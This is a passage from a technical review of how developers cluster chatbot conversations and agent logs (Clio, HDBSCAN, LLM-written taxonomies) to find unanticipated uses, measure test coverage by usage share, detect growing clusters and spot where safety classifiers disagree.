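A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes a two-sentence description of each cluster and a name of at most ten words. It receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 summaries outside the cluster that lie closest to its centre. The outside summaries are meant to prevent labels that are too general. For example, "Help with homework" would fit both a cluster of geometry problems and the neighbouring cluster of algebra problems. Clio drops clusters with too few users or conversations before an analyst sees them.

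A large sample can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in levels. The full list may not fit into one prompt, so Clio embeds the cluster names and descriptions and uses k-means again to form neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then removes duplicates across neighbourhoods, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best, and renames each category based on the clusters assigned to it.

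The number of categories shrinks by the same factor from each level to the next. If n_base is the number of clusters at the bottom, n_top the number wanted at the top and L the number of levels, the factor is (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L − 1)). With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1, so the target for the middle level is about 100 categories. The prompts let the model propose up to 50% more or fewer than the target.

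Analysts can explore the clusters as a tree, opening a broad category to see what is inside, or as a map. To make the map, an algorithm called UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbours together, reduces the 768 numbers to two. The map has no effect on the clusters. Its main advantage is that analysts can colour it by another facet, such as the share of conversations in Spanish, and notice a small area that stands out.

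### One test question on its way up

A WildChat conversation that the paper prints shows how much detail survives. The user pasted in a question about the American colonists' complaints against England, which ended with "(1 Point)". Clio processed it as follows:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Summary | The user wants answers to multiple-choice questions about the colonies and England |
| Base cluster | "Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics" |
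| Intermediate cluster | "Create or answer multiple-choice questions on various subjects" |
| Top cluster | "Assist with academic writing, research, and educational content development" |

The point value suggests that the user was taking a graded test, but the summary omits it. The base cluster then combines people who answer such questions with people who write them, so a pupil taking an exam and a teacher preparing one get the same label. The top-level cluster shows only that the conversation was related to education. Anyone looking for unanticipated contexts therefore has to read the base clusters and use the upper levels mainly to locate the relevant ones.

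### What a run cost in 2024

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. Language models charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word, and the estimate has three parts:

| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting one facet | 130 million | 10 million | $45.00 |
| Labelling clusters | 1 million | 50,000 | $3.75 |
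| Building the hierarchy | 18,000 | 600 | $0.06 |

Reading the conversations accounts for 92% of the total cost, so the estimate depends mostly on how long they are and how many times a model reads them. It assumes an average conversation of 1,000 tokens, a 300-token prompt, a 100-token summary, and 2024 prices for Claude 3 Haiku. If conversations averaged 5,000 tokens, extraction would cost $145 instead of $45. At 1,000 tokens, extracting a second facet in a separate pass would add another $45.

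The paper's cost estimate for labelling looks too low for the procedure it describes. Each cluster requires 100 summaries of 100 tokens each, or 10,000 tokens. At the assumed 100 conversations per cluster, there are 1,000 clusters to label, so the input alone is ten million tokens and costs about $30, ten times the paper's figure. The total would then be about $76. The paper calls its estimate rough, and even the corrected total is small compared with the cost of having people read 100,000 conversations.

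### The facet question

The question put to each conversation has more influence on the result than any other choice, because conversations end up close together only if their answers are similar. Clio's general survey of Claude.ai asked what task the user wanted done. Consider three conversations about correspondence, with invented answers to three different questions:

| Conversation | What is the task? | Who is asking? | What could a bad answer cause? |
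|---|---|---|---|
| Politer email about a dripping tap | Rewriting a letter | A tenant | Mild embarrassment |
| Politer reply to an eviction notice | Rewriting a letter | A tenant | The loss of a home |
| Politer notice of a water shutoff for thirty households | Rewriting a letter | A letting agent | Thirty households without warning |

Clustering by task puts all three in one group, and clustering by user separates only the letting agent. The eviction letter stands out only if the analyst clusters by consequences. The analyst therefore needs several facets, roughly one for each part of a deployment context that the text can reveal, and can cluster each facet separately before looking at combinations. If 4,000 conversations fall under rewriting letters, and 120 of these also fall under the loss of a home or job, that 3% may deserve its own entry even though it would not appear in any task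 label.

Some of these questions have no answer in the transcript. A language model asked who the user is may well guess "a student" from a request about history, and the guess will look as reliable as an answer based on evidence. The prompt should allow "not stated" as an answer, and the analyst should check how often the model uses it.

It is also unclear how specific a facet question should be. In *Principal Trait Analysis*, Ikram, Du and colleagues (2026) grouped sessions by how people worked with an AI system instead of by task. They used 1,540 sessions between 171 students and an AI tutor, and 2,774 sessions between software developers and coding agents. A language model wrote up to five observations about the user's behaviour in each session. One version of the prompt was general, and the other included a theory, such as one about how students regulate their own learning. The researchers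 grouped the observations into 100 small clusters, merged similar clusters, and chose ten traits that best distinguished the users.

The general prompt did better. In one semester, adding its ten traits to earlier assignment scores raised the share of variation in exam scores that a statistical model could explain from 34.2% to 47.8%. The traits from the theory-based prompts gave no significant improvement in either semester. With the developers, the general prompt improved predictions of a session's success by 3.4 points, and the others improved them by 1.4. But the general prompt's gain in the second semester could have been due to chance, and a trait that predicts exam scores doesn't necessarily reveal a new context. The study is still a reason to include at least one open question, such as what is unusual about the situation, among the more specific ones.

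A conversation can also contain more than one context. Clio writes one summary per conversation for each facet, so a chat that moves from a dripping tap to an eviction has to fit into two sentences and one cluster. In *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations*, Pattnayak, Chowdhuri and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model divide each chat into separate concerns before clustering. They obtained about 148,200 concerns from 90,048 support chats at a cloud provider, or 1.6 per chat. This method preserves minor topics, but it can separate a request from the earlier message that explains why it matters.

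### The number of clusters

The total J can't tell an analyst which k to use, because its lowest possible value falls with every additional cluster. For the six requests about code and dreams used earlier to explain k-means, the lowest values are:

| k | Lowest J |
|---|---|
| 1 | 125.7 |
| 2 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 |

Putting each of the six requests in its own cluster gives a perfect score but no information. A common rule of thumb is to plot J against k and stop at the "elbow", the point after which extra clusters bring little improvement. Here the elbow is clearly at k = 2. A third cluster would contain either the Python request or the dream of falling, and the dream of a late father would still be grouped with the dream of lost teeth.

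The elbow rule is a poor guide for discovery because rare uses contribute little to J. Suppose 10,000 familiar requests lie evenly along a line 12 units long, and 50 requests of a new kind sit together 3 units to the side of the line's midpoint. The familiar requests contribute 10,000 × 12² / 12 = 120,000 to J with one centre, and 120,000 / q² with q evenly spaced centres. The new requests contribute about 50 × 3² = 450 until they have their own centre.

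A second centre on the line reduces J by 90,000, so the new requests don't get their own cluster in the best grouping for k = 2. Going from seven centres on the line to eight still reduces J by about 574. Adding a ninth would reduce it by only 394, which is less than the 450 from giving the new requests their own cluster, so they get one at k = 9. With 5 new requests instead of 50, this would happen at about k = 18. Familiar requests in a real sample vary in many directions at once, so it can take far more centres before a rare context gets its own.

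A small k can hide a new context inside a familiar one, while a large k can cause k-means to split a single context by wording or minor details. The resulting pieces are harder to recognise, and privacy rules can hide them. For example, if k-means splits a context of 90 conversations into three clusters of 30, a rule that hides clusters with fewer than 50 conversations removes the whole context.

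Tamkin and colleagues adjust the number of clusters, k, to the sample size and use up to many thousands, but they don't publish the values. They explain that someone could use the values to work out how much coordinated activity they could carry out without forming a distinct cluster. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from calculating how common a use had to be before Clio would have given it its own cluster.

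An analyst who doesn't know the right k can try several values, compare the results and inspect the clusters themselves. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), which describes a system for analysing the logs of AI agents, recommends reading examples from the edge of a cluster as well as from its centre. If those at the edge describe a different activity, the cluster is too broad. If two clusters have almost identical centres and their examples overlap, they are probably two halves of one theme. A cluster that holds a large share of the sample usually combines several behaviours and needs to be clustered again.

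### Leaving some conversations unassigned

K-means puts every conversation into a cluster, even one that resembles nothing else in the sample. Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN find regions where points are closely packed, keep the groups that persist as the required density rises, and leave isolated points unassigned. The analyst chooses a minimum cluster size instead of k. In the example with the line, a minimum of 20 would let HDBSCAN find the 50 new requests, regardless of how many familiar ones there were. If there were only five new requests, it would leave them unassigned.

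Those outliers are worth reading because they will probably include any context that has only just appeared, but they will also include gibberish, accidental messages and ordinary requests in odd wording.

Pattnayak and colleagues tested HDBSCAN on their support chats. They first sorted the concerns into seven service groups, such as storage and billing, then applied UMAP and HDBSCAN within each group, which produced 614 clusters. They measured quality with the silhouette score, which is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is an item's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 for compact, well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones.

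K-means scored 0.28, HDBSCAN alone scored 0.34, and HDBSCAN after UMAP scored 0.72. Most of the improvement came from adding UMAP, but the comparison did not include k-means after UMAP. The k-means run also covered all the concerns at once instead of one service group at a time. The scores therefore support the full procedure but are weak evidence that HDBSCAN groups text better than k-means.

Tamkin and colleagues reached a different conclusion about general conversations. They found that k-means worked surprisingly well for the base clusters, and that HDBSCAN built a worse hierarchy than Claude did. They say that types of conversation blend into one another and don't form separate groups, which may explain the disagreement. Customers of a cloud provider report the same few hundred faults in similar words, which produces dense groups with gaps between them. People ask a general chatbot for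 everything between a birthday poem and a eulogy, so there are fewer gaps for a method like HDBSCAN to find.

### Merging clusters with a language model

Another way to avoid choosing k precisely is to start with too many clusters and have a language model merge those that belong together. Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, summarise the user's goal in each conversation, embed the summaries, and run k-means with a deliberately high k. A language model describes each cluster after reading ten summaries from inside it and ten from outside. The algorithm then picks the two clusters with the most similar descriptions and asks the model whether to merge them, showing it ten summaries from each and ten from elsewhere. After a merge, the model writes a new description. The process stops once the model has rejected as many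 merges in a row as there are clusters left. With 60 clusters left, for example, it stops after 60 consecutive rejections, although there are 1,770 possible pairs.

The team ran this on five sets of conversations: 1,000 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 1,000 about programming, 380 about insurance underwriting, 351 about online shopping, and 1,043 about databases and other technical tasks. They repeated each run to see whether the same conversations ended up together. The clusters were very stable in every set except programming and insurance. For comparison, they gave GPT-4.1 up to 250 conversations from each set, one at a time, and let it reuse an existing label or invent a new one. Those labels changed with the order of the conversations, and the model put all the shopping conversations into a single category.

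The two failures probably come from the facet question. The team points out that one could group the insurance conversations by underwriting task or type of business, and the programming conversations by kind of question or programming language. A model may therefore choose different groupings on different runs. Separate facets for task and business might well have fixed this, but the team didn't test that.

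Stability also doesn't guarantee useful clusters, since an algorithm can make the same mistake on every run. Merging clusters can correct a k that was too large, but not one that was too small. If the first round of k-means grouped the eviction letters with other polite emails, no later step will separate them.

### Categories written by a language model

In *TnT-LLM*, Wan, Safavi and colleagues (2024) use a language model to write a list of categories, called a taxonomy, and to label some conversations with those categories. They then train small classifiers on these labels to categorize the remaining conversations with less compute. They applied the method to conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a search chatbot.

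Clustering still has a minor role in this approach. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) gives a version of the algorithm that divides the summaries with k-means, then takes some from each cluster in turn so that every batch is varied. The model writes a first taxonomy from one batch and revises it after each new one, stopping when the taxonomy's score hasn't improved for three rounds. Sampling the clusters in turn gives small clusters the same weight as large ones in the early batches, so a rare use has a better chance of influencing the taxonomy than in a random batch. LLooM, another 2024 system, also uses a language model to find concepts in text, and Tamkin and colleagues describe it as similar in design to Clio.

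Fixed categories make it easy to compare one month with the next, because the definitions don't change between runs. But they can hide unanticipated uses, which clustering was supposed to reveal. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace chatbot, combined categories chosen by the company's product managers with categories that TnT-LLM had derived from WildChat, which contains conversations with a different chatbot. It then used GPT-4.1-mini to classify one random prompt from each conversation, with three further prompts as context. An office use missing from both sets of categories would have ended up in the nearest familiar one, much as k-means with too few centres puts an unusual conversation in the nearest cluster.

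A "none of these" option helps if somebody clusters the items it collects. In Dar's system, a model sorts items by written definitions and can choose this option. The system also leaves an item uncategorised if the model's confidence is low.

### Adding new conversations to old clusters

Clusters become outdated as use changes, but rerunning the whole analysis each month creates new clusters with new names, which makes it hard to tell whether a use has grown or just moved to a different cluster. Pattnayak and colleagues' system keeps the old clusters and adds to them. For each new concern, it finds the five existing clusters in the same service group with the closest centres, and a language model chooses which one fits, if any. Concerns that fit none go into a pool. After each update, the model checks whether at least ten concerns in the pool are similar enough to form a new cluster.

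The system also repairs clusters that have become too broad. It calculates the average distance of a cluster's members from its centre and compares it with earlier values:

Z = (current average − mean of earlier averages) / standard deviation of earlier averages

If Z is 2 or more and the service group scores below a set quality limit, the language model splits the cluster. If two clusters have very similar centres (cosine similarity above 0.92, where 1 means they point in the same direction), the model decides whether to merge them. Clusters with few members and no additions for 30 days become candidates for removal, but the system archives them instead of deleting them.

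Over 90 days, with 400 to 500 new chats a day, the system made 61 splits and removed 12 clusters. The language model approved 31 of 43 possible merges (the paper's conclusion gives 34 approved). One billing cluster had grown to include refunds, invoice errors, automatic renewals and discount codes, and the model divided it into three. The merges raised the average silhouette score from 0.63 to 0.70. In the computing group on day 30, the score was 0.72 when the language model placed new concerns in clusters, compared with 0.53 when the system chose the nearest cluster centre. Silhouette scores measure how compact the clusters are, so they don't show whether support staff found new problems sooner.

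The rule for splitting clusters can miss a rare context if the language model wrongly adds its concerns to a large existing cluster. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 members at an average distance of 0.40, and earlier averages varied with a standard deviation of 0.03. Adding 20 concerns of a new kind at a distance of 0.80 raises the average only to 0.408, for a Z of about 0.26. Ignoring the small movement of the centre, it would take 177 such concerns to reach a Z of 2. If the model had put the 20 concerns in the pool instead, there would have been twice as many as the system needs to consider a new cluster. Detecting a rare context therefore depends heavily on the model putting concerns in the pool when no existing cluster fits.

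The initial sorting into service groups also affects the results. The "Others" group had the fewest concerns (10,044) but contained 105 clusters, averaging 96 concerns each, compared with 318 in the computing group. A leftover category with many small topics is a natural place to look for uses that the designers of the seven groups hadn't expected.

A developer can keep the old clusters to track trends and also cluster conversations again every few months without using the old labels. The new clusters can reveal contexts that were hidden inside the old ones. Dar's system supports both by keeping each version of the categories unchanged, so an analyst can sort old logs with new categories or new logs with old ones.

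### Logs of agents

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running code or searching files. Its logs can be far too long to summarise like a chat. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) examines 3,973 logs of coding agents working on a standard set of software problems. The logs average 35,664 lines and about three million characters, or about 760,000 tokens at roughly four characters per token. Reading 100,000 such logs at Clio's 2024 price would have cost around $19,000, compared with $32.50 for the same number of chats. A two-sentence summary would also leave out nearly everything the agent did.

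*Graphectory Viewer* shortens a log by turning it into a graph. It combines repeated actions into one node and links each action to the one that follows it. The average log becomes a graph of about 35 nodes and 50 links. Even logs from agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, which average 144,587 lines, become graphs of about 46 nodes. Loops and backtracking are easy to see because the links return to nodes the agent has already visited.

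The order of an agent's actions can be misleading about which ones are related. *AgentTrails* (2026) points out that an agent may use a file it created many steps earlier, while two neighbouring actions may be unrelated, and that logs rarely record these links. The paper's prototype reconstructs the links by tracking which action produced each piece of data and which later used it, then groups similar tool calls.

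Dar's system clusters individual steps instead of whole runs. It embeds every message, tool call and result, groups them with k-means, and has a language model name each cluster from a few examples. Much of an agent's log consists of fixed phrases, such as tool names and error messages, so a simple text search can sort some steps more precisely than embeddings. A run then becomes a short sequence of labels, and analysts can look for common or unusual sequences. Dar reports that most of the examples from real use came from k-means without any of the later refinements. But the system doesn't yet handle several agents working together, and long blocks of code can distort the clusters.

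Rare steps in an agent's run need the same care as rare conversations. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) clusters the final answers of an agent that decides whether to grant access to a resource. It uses k-means, with k chosen by the elbow rule, and finds groups of 58 and 37 answers and three groups of one. It treats the three single answers as negligible. That may be reasonable for comparing good runs with bad ones, but in a search for unanticipated contexts those three answers would be among the first to read.

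Clusters of steps also describe what the agent did, not why somebody started it. An agent that lists every file in a company's cloud storage takes much the same steps for an owner preparing an audit as for an intruder looking for something to steal. To identify the context, the analyst can cluster users' opening requests using Clio's method, then compare the sequences of steps within each cluster. A request for a routine audit followed by a sequence of steps that no other audit contains is worth examining, even if the request and the individual steps look familiar.

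## Finding the clusters that testing did not cover

To find uses that the developer failed to foresee or test, the analyst compares the labelled clusters, which show what people do with the system, with the test items and written record of expected uses that the developer had at release. The clusters alone don't identify these uses, because a cluster about dreams looks the same whether the developer ran many tests on dreams or none. The analyst can also compare the clusters with older logs to see which uses are growing, and with the flags from the developer's safety classifiers to see which uses those classifiers misjudge.

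### Placing test items among the clusters

The simplest approach is to process each test item like a conversation. The language model that summarised the conversations answers the same facet question about the test item, the same program embeds the answer, and the analyst assigns the item to the cluster with the nearest centre. The steps have to match, because if the analyst embeds conversations as two-sentence summaries but tests as raw multiple-choice questions, the embeddings will differ partly due to format.

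Every test item has a nearest cluster centre, even if no user has ever asked anything like it, so the analyst also needs a distance cut-off. One option is to reject any item that lies farther from the centre than 95% of the cluster's conversations. The rejected items may still be good tests, since many will be deliberate attacks or checks for rare catastrophes, which ought to look different from everyday traffic.

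Alternatively, a language model can read the cluster labels and assign each test item to a cluster. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a similar method with fixed categories instead of clusters. They sampled tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents and had GPT-5 match them to categories from O*NET, a US government database of occupations and work activities. GPT-5 found no suitable work domain for 8.0% of the tasks. When two people checked 90 of the mappings by hand, agreement was about 90%.

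An untested cluster can look tested if the model assigns one in ten test items to the wrong cluster. Suppose 1,000 test items belong to three of five clusters, and the model puts 100 of them in randomly chosen wrong clusters. Each of the two untested clusters then receives about 25 items, so a cluster should count as tested only if it contains more than a few.

### Computing coverage

With clusters standing in for contexts, the analyst can compute coverage by adding up the usage shares of all clusters that contain enough test items:

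coverage = Σ (over clusters j with tⱼ ≥ m) uⱼ

Here uⱼ is the share of conversations in cluster j, tⱼ is the number of test items in it, and m is the minimum number that counts as enough. Take a chatbot with five clusters and 1,000 test items (the topics and figures are invented):

| Cluster | Share of use | Test items | In the record of expected uses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 40% | 500 | Yes |
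| Writing and editing | 30% | 300 | Yes |
| Health questions | 20% | 200 | Yes |
| Crossword hints | 8% | 0 | No |
| Replies to eviction and debt notices | 2% | 0 | Yes, with no test beside it |

With a minimum of 100 items, coverage is 40% + 30% + 20% = 90%. The last column shows how the two untested clusters differ. Unlike the crosswords, the eviction notices were a use that somebody foresaw but never wrote a test for.

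Passing all 1,000 tests gives no information about the other 10%. If the chatbot fails on every eviction notice and on nothing else, it passes every test and still fails in 2% of conversations. More generally, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that failures may be confined to inputs that tests almost never include but users send constantly. A clean result therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the test distribution to the real one.

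The minimum should depend on what the tests are meant to rule out. If a model fails at a rate p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1%, Kaur calculates that it takes 299 tests to bring this probability below 5%. Tests written from a few templates are worth less, because a model that passes one version will probably pass the others. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (g − 1)ρ, where g is the number of tests per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten tests per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. Applied to the five clusters, these requirements change the result completely:

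| A clean result should rule out | Tests needed in each cluster | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Failure in 10% of cases | 29 | 90% |
| Failure in 1% of cases | 299 | 70% |
| Failure in 1% of cases, ten tests per template | 569 | 0% |
| Failure in 0.1% of cases | 2,995 | 0% |

Coverage also depends on the number of clusters. Suppose the programming cluster splits into Python (15% of use), web development (15%) and spreadsheets (10%), and all 500 programming tests are in Python. Coverage falls from 90% to 65%, although neither the tests nor the users have changed. A developer could raise its coverage by choosing broader clusters, so two coverage figures are comparable only if they use the same clusters and the same minimum.

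Unlogged use widens the uncertainty further. If the logs record 60% of all use and testing covered 90% of that logged use, then testing covered between 54% and 94% of all use.

### Ranking the untested clusters

A real analysis may leave hundreds of clusters without enough tests, and the developer has to decide which to examine first. Three quantities help: the cluster's share of use, its distance from the nearest test item, and the harm a bad answer could do. The distance matters because a cluster close to existing tests may need only a few more of the same kind, while a distant one may need somebody who knows the subject. A crude score multiplies all three:

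| Cluster | Share of use (%) | Distance to nearest test | Harm (1 to 5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword hints | 8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Replies to eviction and debt notices | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.0 |

Eviction notices come first despite being a quarter as common as crosswords, and they stay first as long as their harm score is more than 1.6 times as high. But harm scores only rank the harms, so multiplying by four wrongly treats losing a home as four times as bad as a wrong crossword answer. It is safer to sort the clusters by each column separately and look at the top of all three lists.

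If the analyst measures only the distance to the nearest test item, a single stray item can make a cluster look closer to the tests than it is. The analyst can use the distance to the fifth-nearest item instead, and measure it from each conversation as well as from the cluster's centre, since a broad cluster may have tests near its middle and none near its edge.

An average distance between all tests and all conversations is much less useful, because two ordinary requests picked at random, perhaps one about Python and one about a birthday poem, have little in common. Even a test set drawn at random from real use would have a low average similarity to it. Kaur embedded two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, together with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The average similarity was 0.19 within the benchmarks and 0.055 between the benchmarks and the real queries, but the lower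 figure alone doesn't show a large gap. Kaur points out that the real queries represent ordinary use, so the figures don't show how far the benchmarks are from the real attacks they were designed to imitate.

### A shared topic is not a shared context

The 200 test items in the health cluster might all come from medical exams. An exam question gives the patient's age, symptoms and test results, omits most irrelevant details, and offers a few possible answers. A frightened person may write that their chest has felt strange since dinner and ask whether it was the curry. A model could summarise either request as "The user wants to know what is causing chest pain", so their embeddings would be nearly the same. The cluster would then count as covered, and the ranking would also miss the problem because the cluster's distance from the nearest test would be close to zero.

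A language model's performance when tested alone can reveal little about how well people do when they use it. In a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults one of ten medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. When the language models were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group that mostly relied on internet searches or their own knowledge.

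The researchers also tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam while participants using it scored below 20%. Part of the reason was that participants left out information the model needed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only some of it.

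The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also acting out a scenario rather than worrying about their own symptoms. The gap may therefore be a different size for current models and real patients. But because the exam scores were such a poor guide to how people fared, the patient's question counts as a new context for the models tested.

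If people asking about their own symptoms account for 16 of the health cluster's 20 percentage points, and all 200 tests resemble the conversations in the other 4, coverage is 74% instead of 90%. Such people are easy to find in public data. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) identified about 11,000 health conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and examined how users give incomplete context or ask leading questions that invite the model to agree.

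The same problem exists outside medicine. Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, compared about 6,000 real questions on climate change with ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. They labelled each question by topic, the user's purpose and the form of answer needed. About 60% of the benchmark questions were fact lookups, roughly 40 percentage points more than among real users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing. Topic alone does not explain the differences in purpose and form, because they remained when Liu and colleagues compared only questions on atmospheric science, the subject of most of the benchmark.

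ClimaQA is a single benchmark meant to test graduate-level science, so it was unlikely to resemble everyday questions. The method of comparison is more widely useful. An analyst can compute coverage for each combination of topic, purpose and form, so that a factual question no longer counts as coverage for a request for advice on the same topic. But 25 topics, 8 broad purposes and 8 broad forms make 1,600 combinations, which would require 478,400 tests at 299 per combination. Most combinations will be rare or harmless, so a developer can start with those that are common or have high stakes.

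An easier check is to compare the raw text as well as the summaries. If a cluster's summaries are close to the tests but its original messages are far from them, the tests may cover the topic but not the context. The difference could also come only from spelling or length, so someone still has to read the messages and tests side by side.

### Comparisons with research benchmarks

Researchers began comparing real requests with existing tests soon after chatbots became popular. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to upload through a browser extension. GPT-4 wrote free-form labels for 94,145 samples, producing 13,783 task types, which the team then grouped. Three graduate students checked 100 samples and found none of the labels entirely wrong.

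For comparison, the team examined 2,911 English text datasets from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. More than two thirds of the datasets were for question answering or text classification, while almost all the user requests called for free-form writing. The team described six overlooked kinds of request, which together made up 23.3% of the samples: analysis (7.3%), evaluation (4%), discussion (3.8%), advice (3%), planning (2.7%) and design (2.5%).

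The study compared requests with what academics had studied, not with what any developer tested before release. It also counted datasets without regard to their size or how often people used them. People who upload their conversations probably choose interesting ones, so the 23.3% may be too high for ordinary use. The study still showed how to put tests and requests into the same categories, and later work differs mainly in what it counts.

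Wang and colleagues measure coverage as the share of categories that at least one benchmark task reaches, regardless of how much work falls into each category. Across all 43 benchmarks, coverage is 56.5% for work domains and 85.4% for skills. The domain figure apparently means that the benchmarks reach 13 of O*NET's 23 broad job families, since every domain figure in their results is a multiple of 1/23. Coverage of the 743 computer-using occupations within those families would presumably be much lower.

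On the five invented clusters, this measure would give 3 out of 5, or 60%, compared with 90% when weighted by use. The unweighted figure better highlights small neglected categories, while the weighted one shows how much daily use is untested. The number of tests has little effect on either figure. WebShop, a benchmark of 12,251 online shopping tasks, covered 8.7% of the domains, while GDPval, with 220 tasks, covered 47.8%.

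Wang and colleagues also found that the benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Legal work makes up 0.3% of the mapped tasks and management 1.4%, although about 70% of legal work and 88% of management work is digital. Employment data is a poor substitute for usage logs, since a large profession may hardly use AI, but it can suggest contexts where people don't yet use a system.

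In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) weight six AI capabilities by actual use. They took Anthropic's published figures on more than four million Claude.ai prompts, selected the 100 most common work tasks, and linked each to one or more of these capabilities. Reviewing work, such as checking an email for tone, was relevant to 58.9% of this use, and data structuring, such as reformatting references, to 4.0%. They found no widely used benchmark for either.

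The gap for reviewing is probably smaller than it looks, because Miller and Tang let a task count towards several capabilities but assigned each benchmark to only one. They counted correcting software errors as both technical assistance and reviewing work, but counted SWE-bench, which consists of fixing software bugs, only as technical assistance. The 100 tasks make up only slightly more than half of the prompts, and an unanticipated context is more likely to be among the rest.

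Tests can also have gaps that don't appear in any log because users haven't run into them yet. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) looked for these gaps inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of concepts, each with a short label. They then measured how strongly the items in ten benchmarks activated each concept.

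Bohacek and colleagues found 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, that were missing from all ten benchmarks, including some legal ones. Concepts about the assistant itself, such as keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for roleplay, were among the least covered. This method needs no usage data, but it can find gaps only for concepts that the autoencoder has learned, and it cannot show whether anybody needs them. The researchers used a language model to judge which concepts were relevant to each benchmark, and it accepted between 4.9% and 34.5% of them for the main model they studied. A developer could also narrow the list by running a sample of real conversations through the same autoencoder and keeping the missing concepts that those conversations often activate.

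### Clusters that are growing

Coverage can fall while the tests stay the same. If eviction and debt notices grow from 2% to 4% of use at the expense of programming, coverage drops from 90% to 88%. The way people write prompts can also change a lot. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared datasets from different times using MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are. Lower scores mean a larger difference, and the average was 0.54, against a baseline of 0.96. A low score indicates that use has changed but doesn't identify which uses changed, so the analyst also has to compare individual clusters.

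To do this, the analyst assigns the conversations from both periods to the same clusters and looks for shares that have risen by more than chance would explain. For two samples of equal size, and a cluster that holds a small part of each, a convenient measure is

z = (b − a) / √(a + b)

where a and b are the numbers of conversations in the cluster in the earlier and later samples. Suppose a cluster has 20 conversations in a sample of 100,000 from March and 45 in a sample of the same size from April. Then z = 25 / √65, or about 3.1. If nothing had changed, a value this high would occur about once in 1,000 comparisons, which looks like strong evidence of growth.

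But the analyst is checking 3,000 clusters, and about three would pass this bar by chance even if nobody's behaviour had changed. If 30 pass, roughly 27 of the increases are probably real, but if four pass, most of them may be noise.

One way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold. To keep the chance of even one false alarm among 3,000 clusters below about 5%, z has to exceed about 4.15, so a cluster that started at 20 would have to reach 57 instead of 45. This delays the discovery of contexts that really are growing. It is often better to draw a second pair of samples and retest only the clusters that passed. A lenient threshold of z = 1.64 then removes 95% of the false alarms, while a cluster whose true growth matches the first estimate passes about 93% of the time. Both months need a fresh sample, because an unusually low count in March produces a false increase just as easily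 as an unusually high one in April.

The value of z depends heavily on sample size. With 10,000 conversations a month, the same growth would be a rise from roughly 2 conversations to 4 or 5, and z would be about 1. With a million conversations a month, z would be almost 10.

The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent. If every person in the cluster contributed three conversations, z would fall from 3.1 to about 1.8, and if one person wrote all the extra ones, there might be no trend. Counting users as well as conversations guards against this. For seasonal subjects such as schoolwork, comparing September with the previous September is more informative than comparing it with July.

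Sorting by z alone favours large clusters. A cluster that grows from 5,000 to 5,400 per 100,000 has a z of about 4, although it has grown by only 8%, while the one that went from 20 to 45 has more than doubled. A sensible approach is to use z to discard probable noise, then sort the remaining clusters by how many times larger they have become. Clio's map can colour clusters by growth rate, which makes it easier to spot related small clusters that are growing together. A growing cluster with no test items should move up the list even if its present share is tiny.

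### Where safety classifiers disagree

Developers also run classifiers on live conversations to flag harmful ones. The people who built these classifiers had particular situations in mind, so if a classifier behaves oddly in one cluster, that cluster may be a context they didn't expect. Schwartz and Waters give the example of a filter that reacts to the term "self-harm" in the same way whether it comes from a public health campaign or a person in crisis.

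To look for such cases, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a random sample of Claude.ai conversations and rate each from 1 to 5 for concern. For every cluster, they plotted the average score against the share of conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally rose together (correlation 0.71), but each accounted for only about half of the variation in the other. The informative clusters were those far from this trend.

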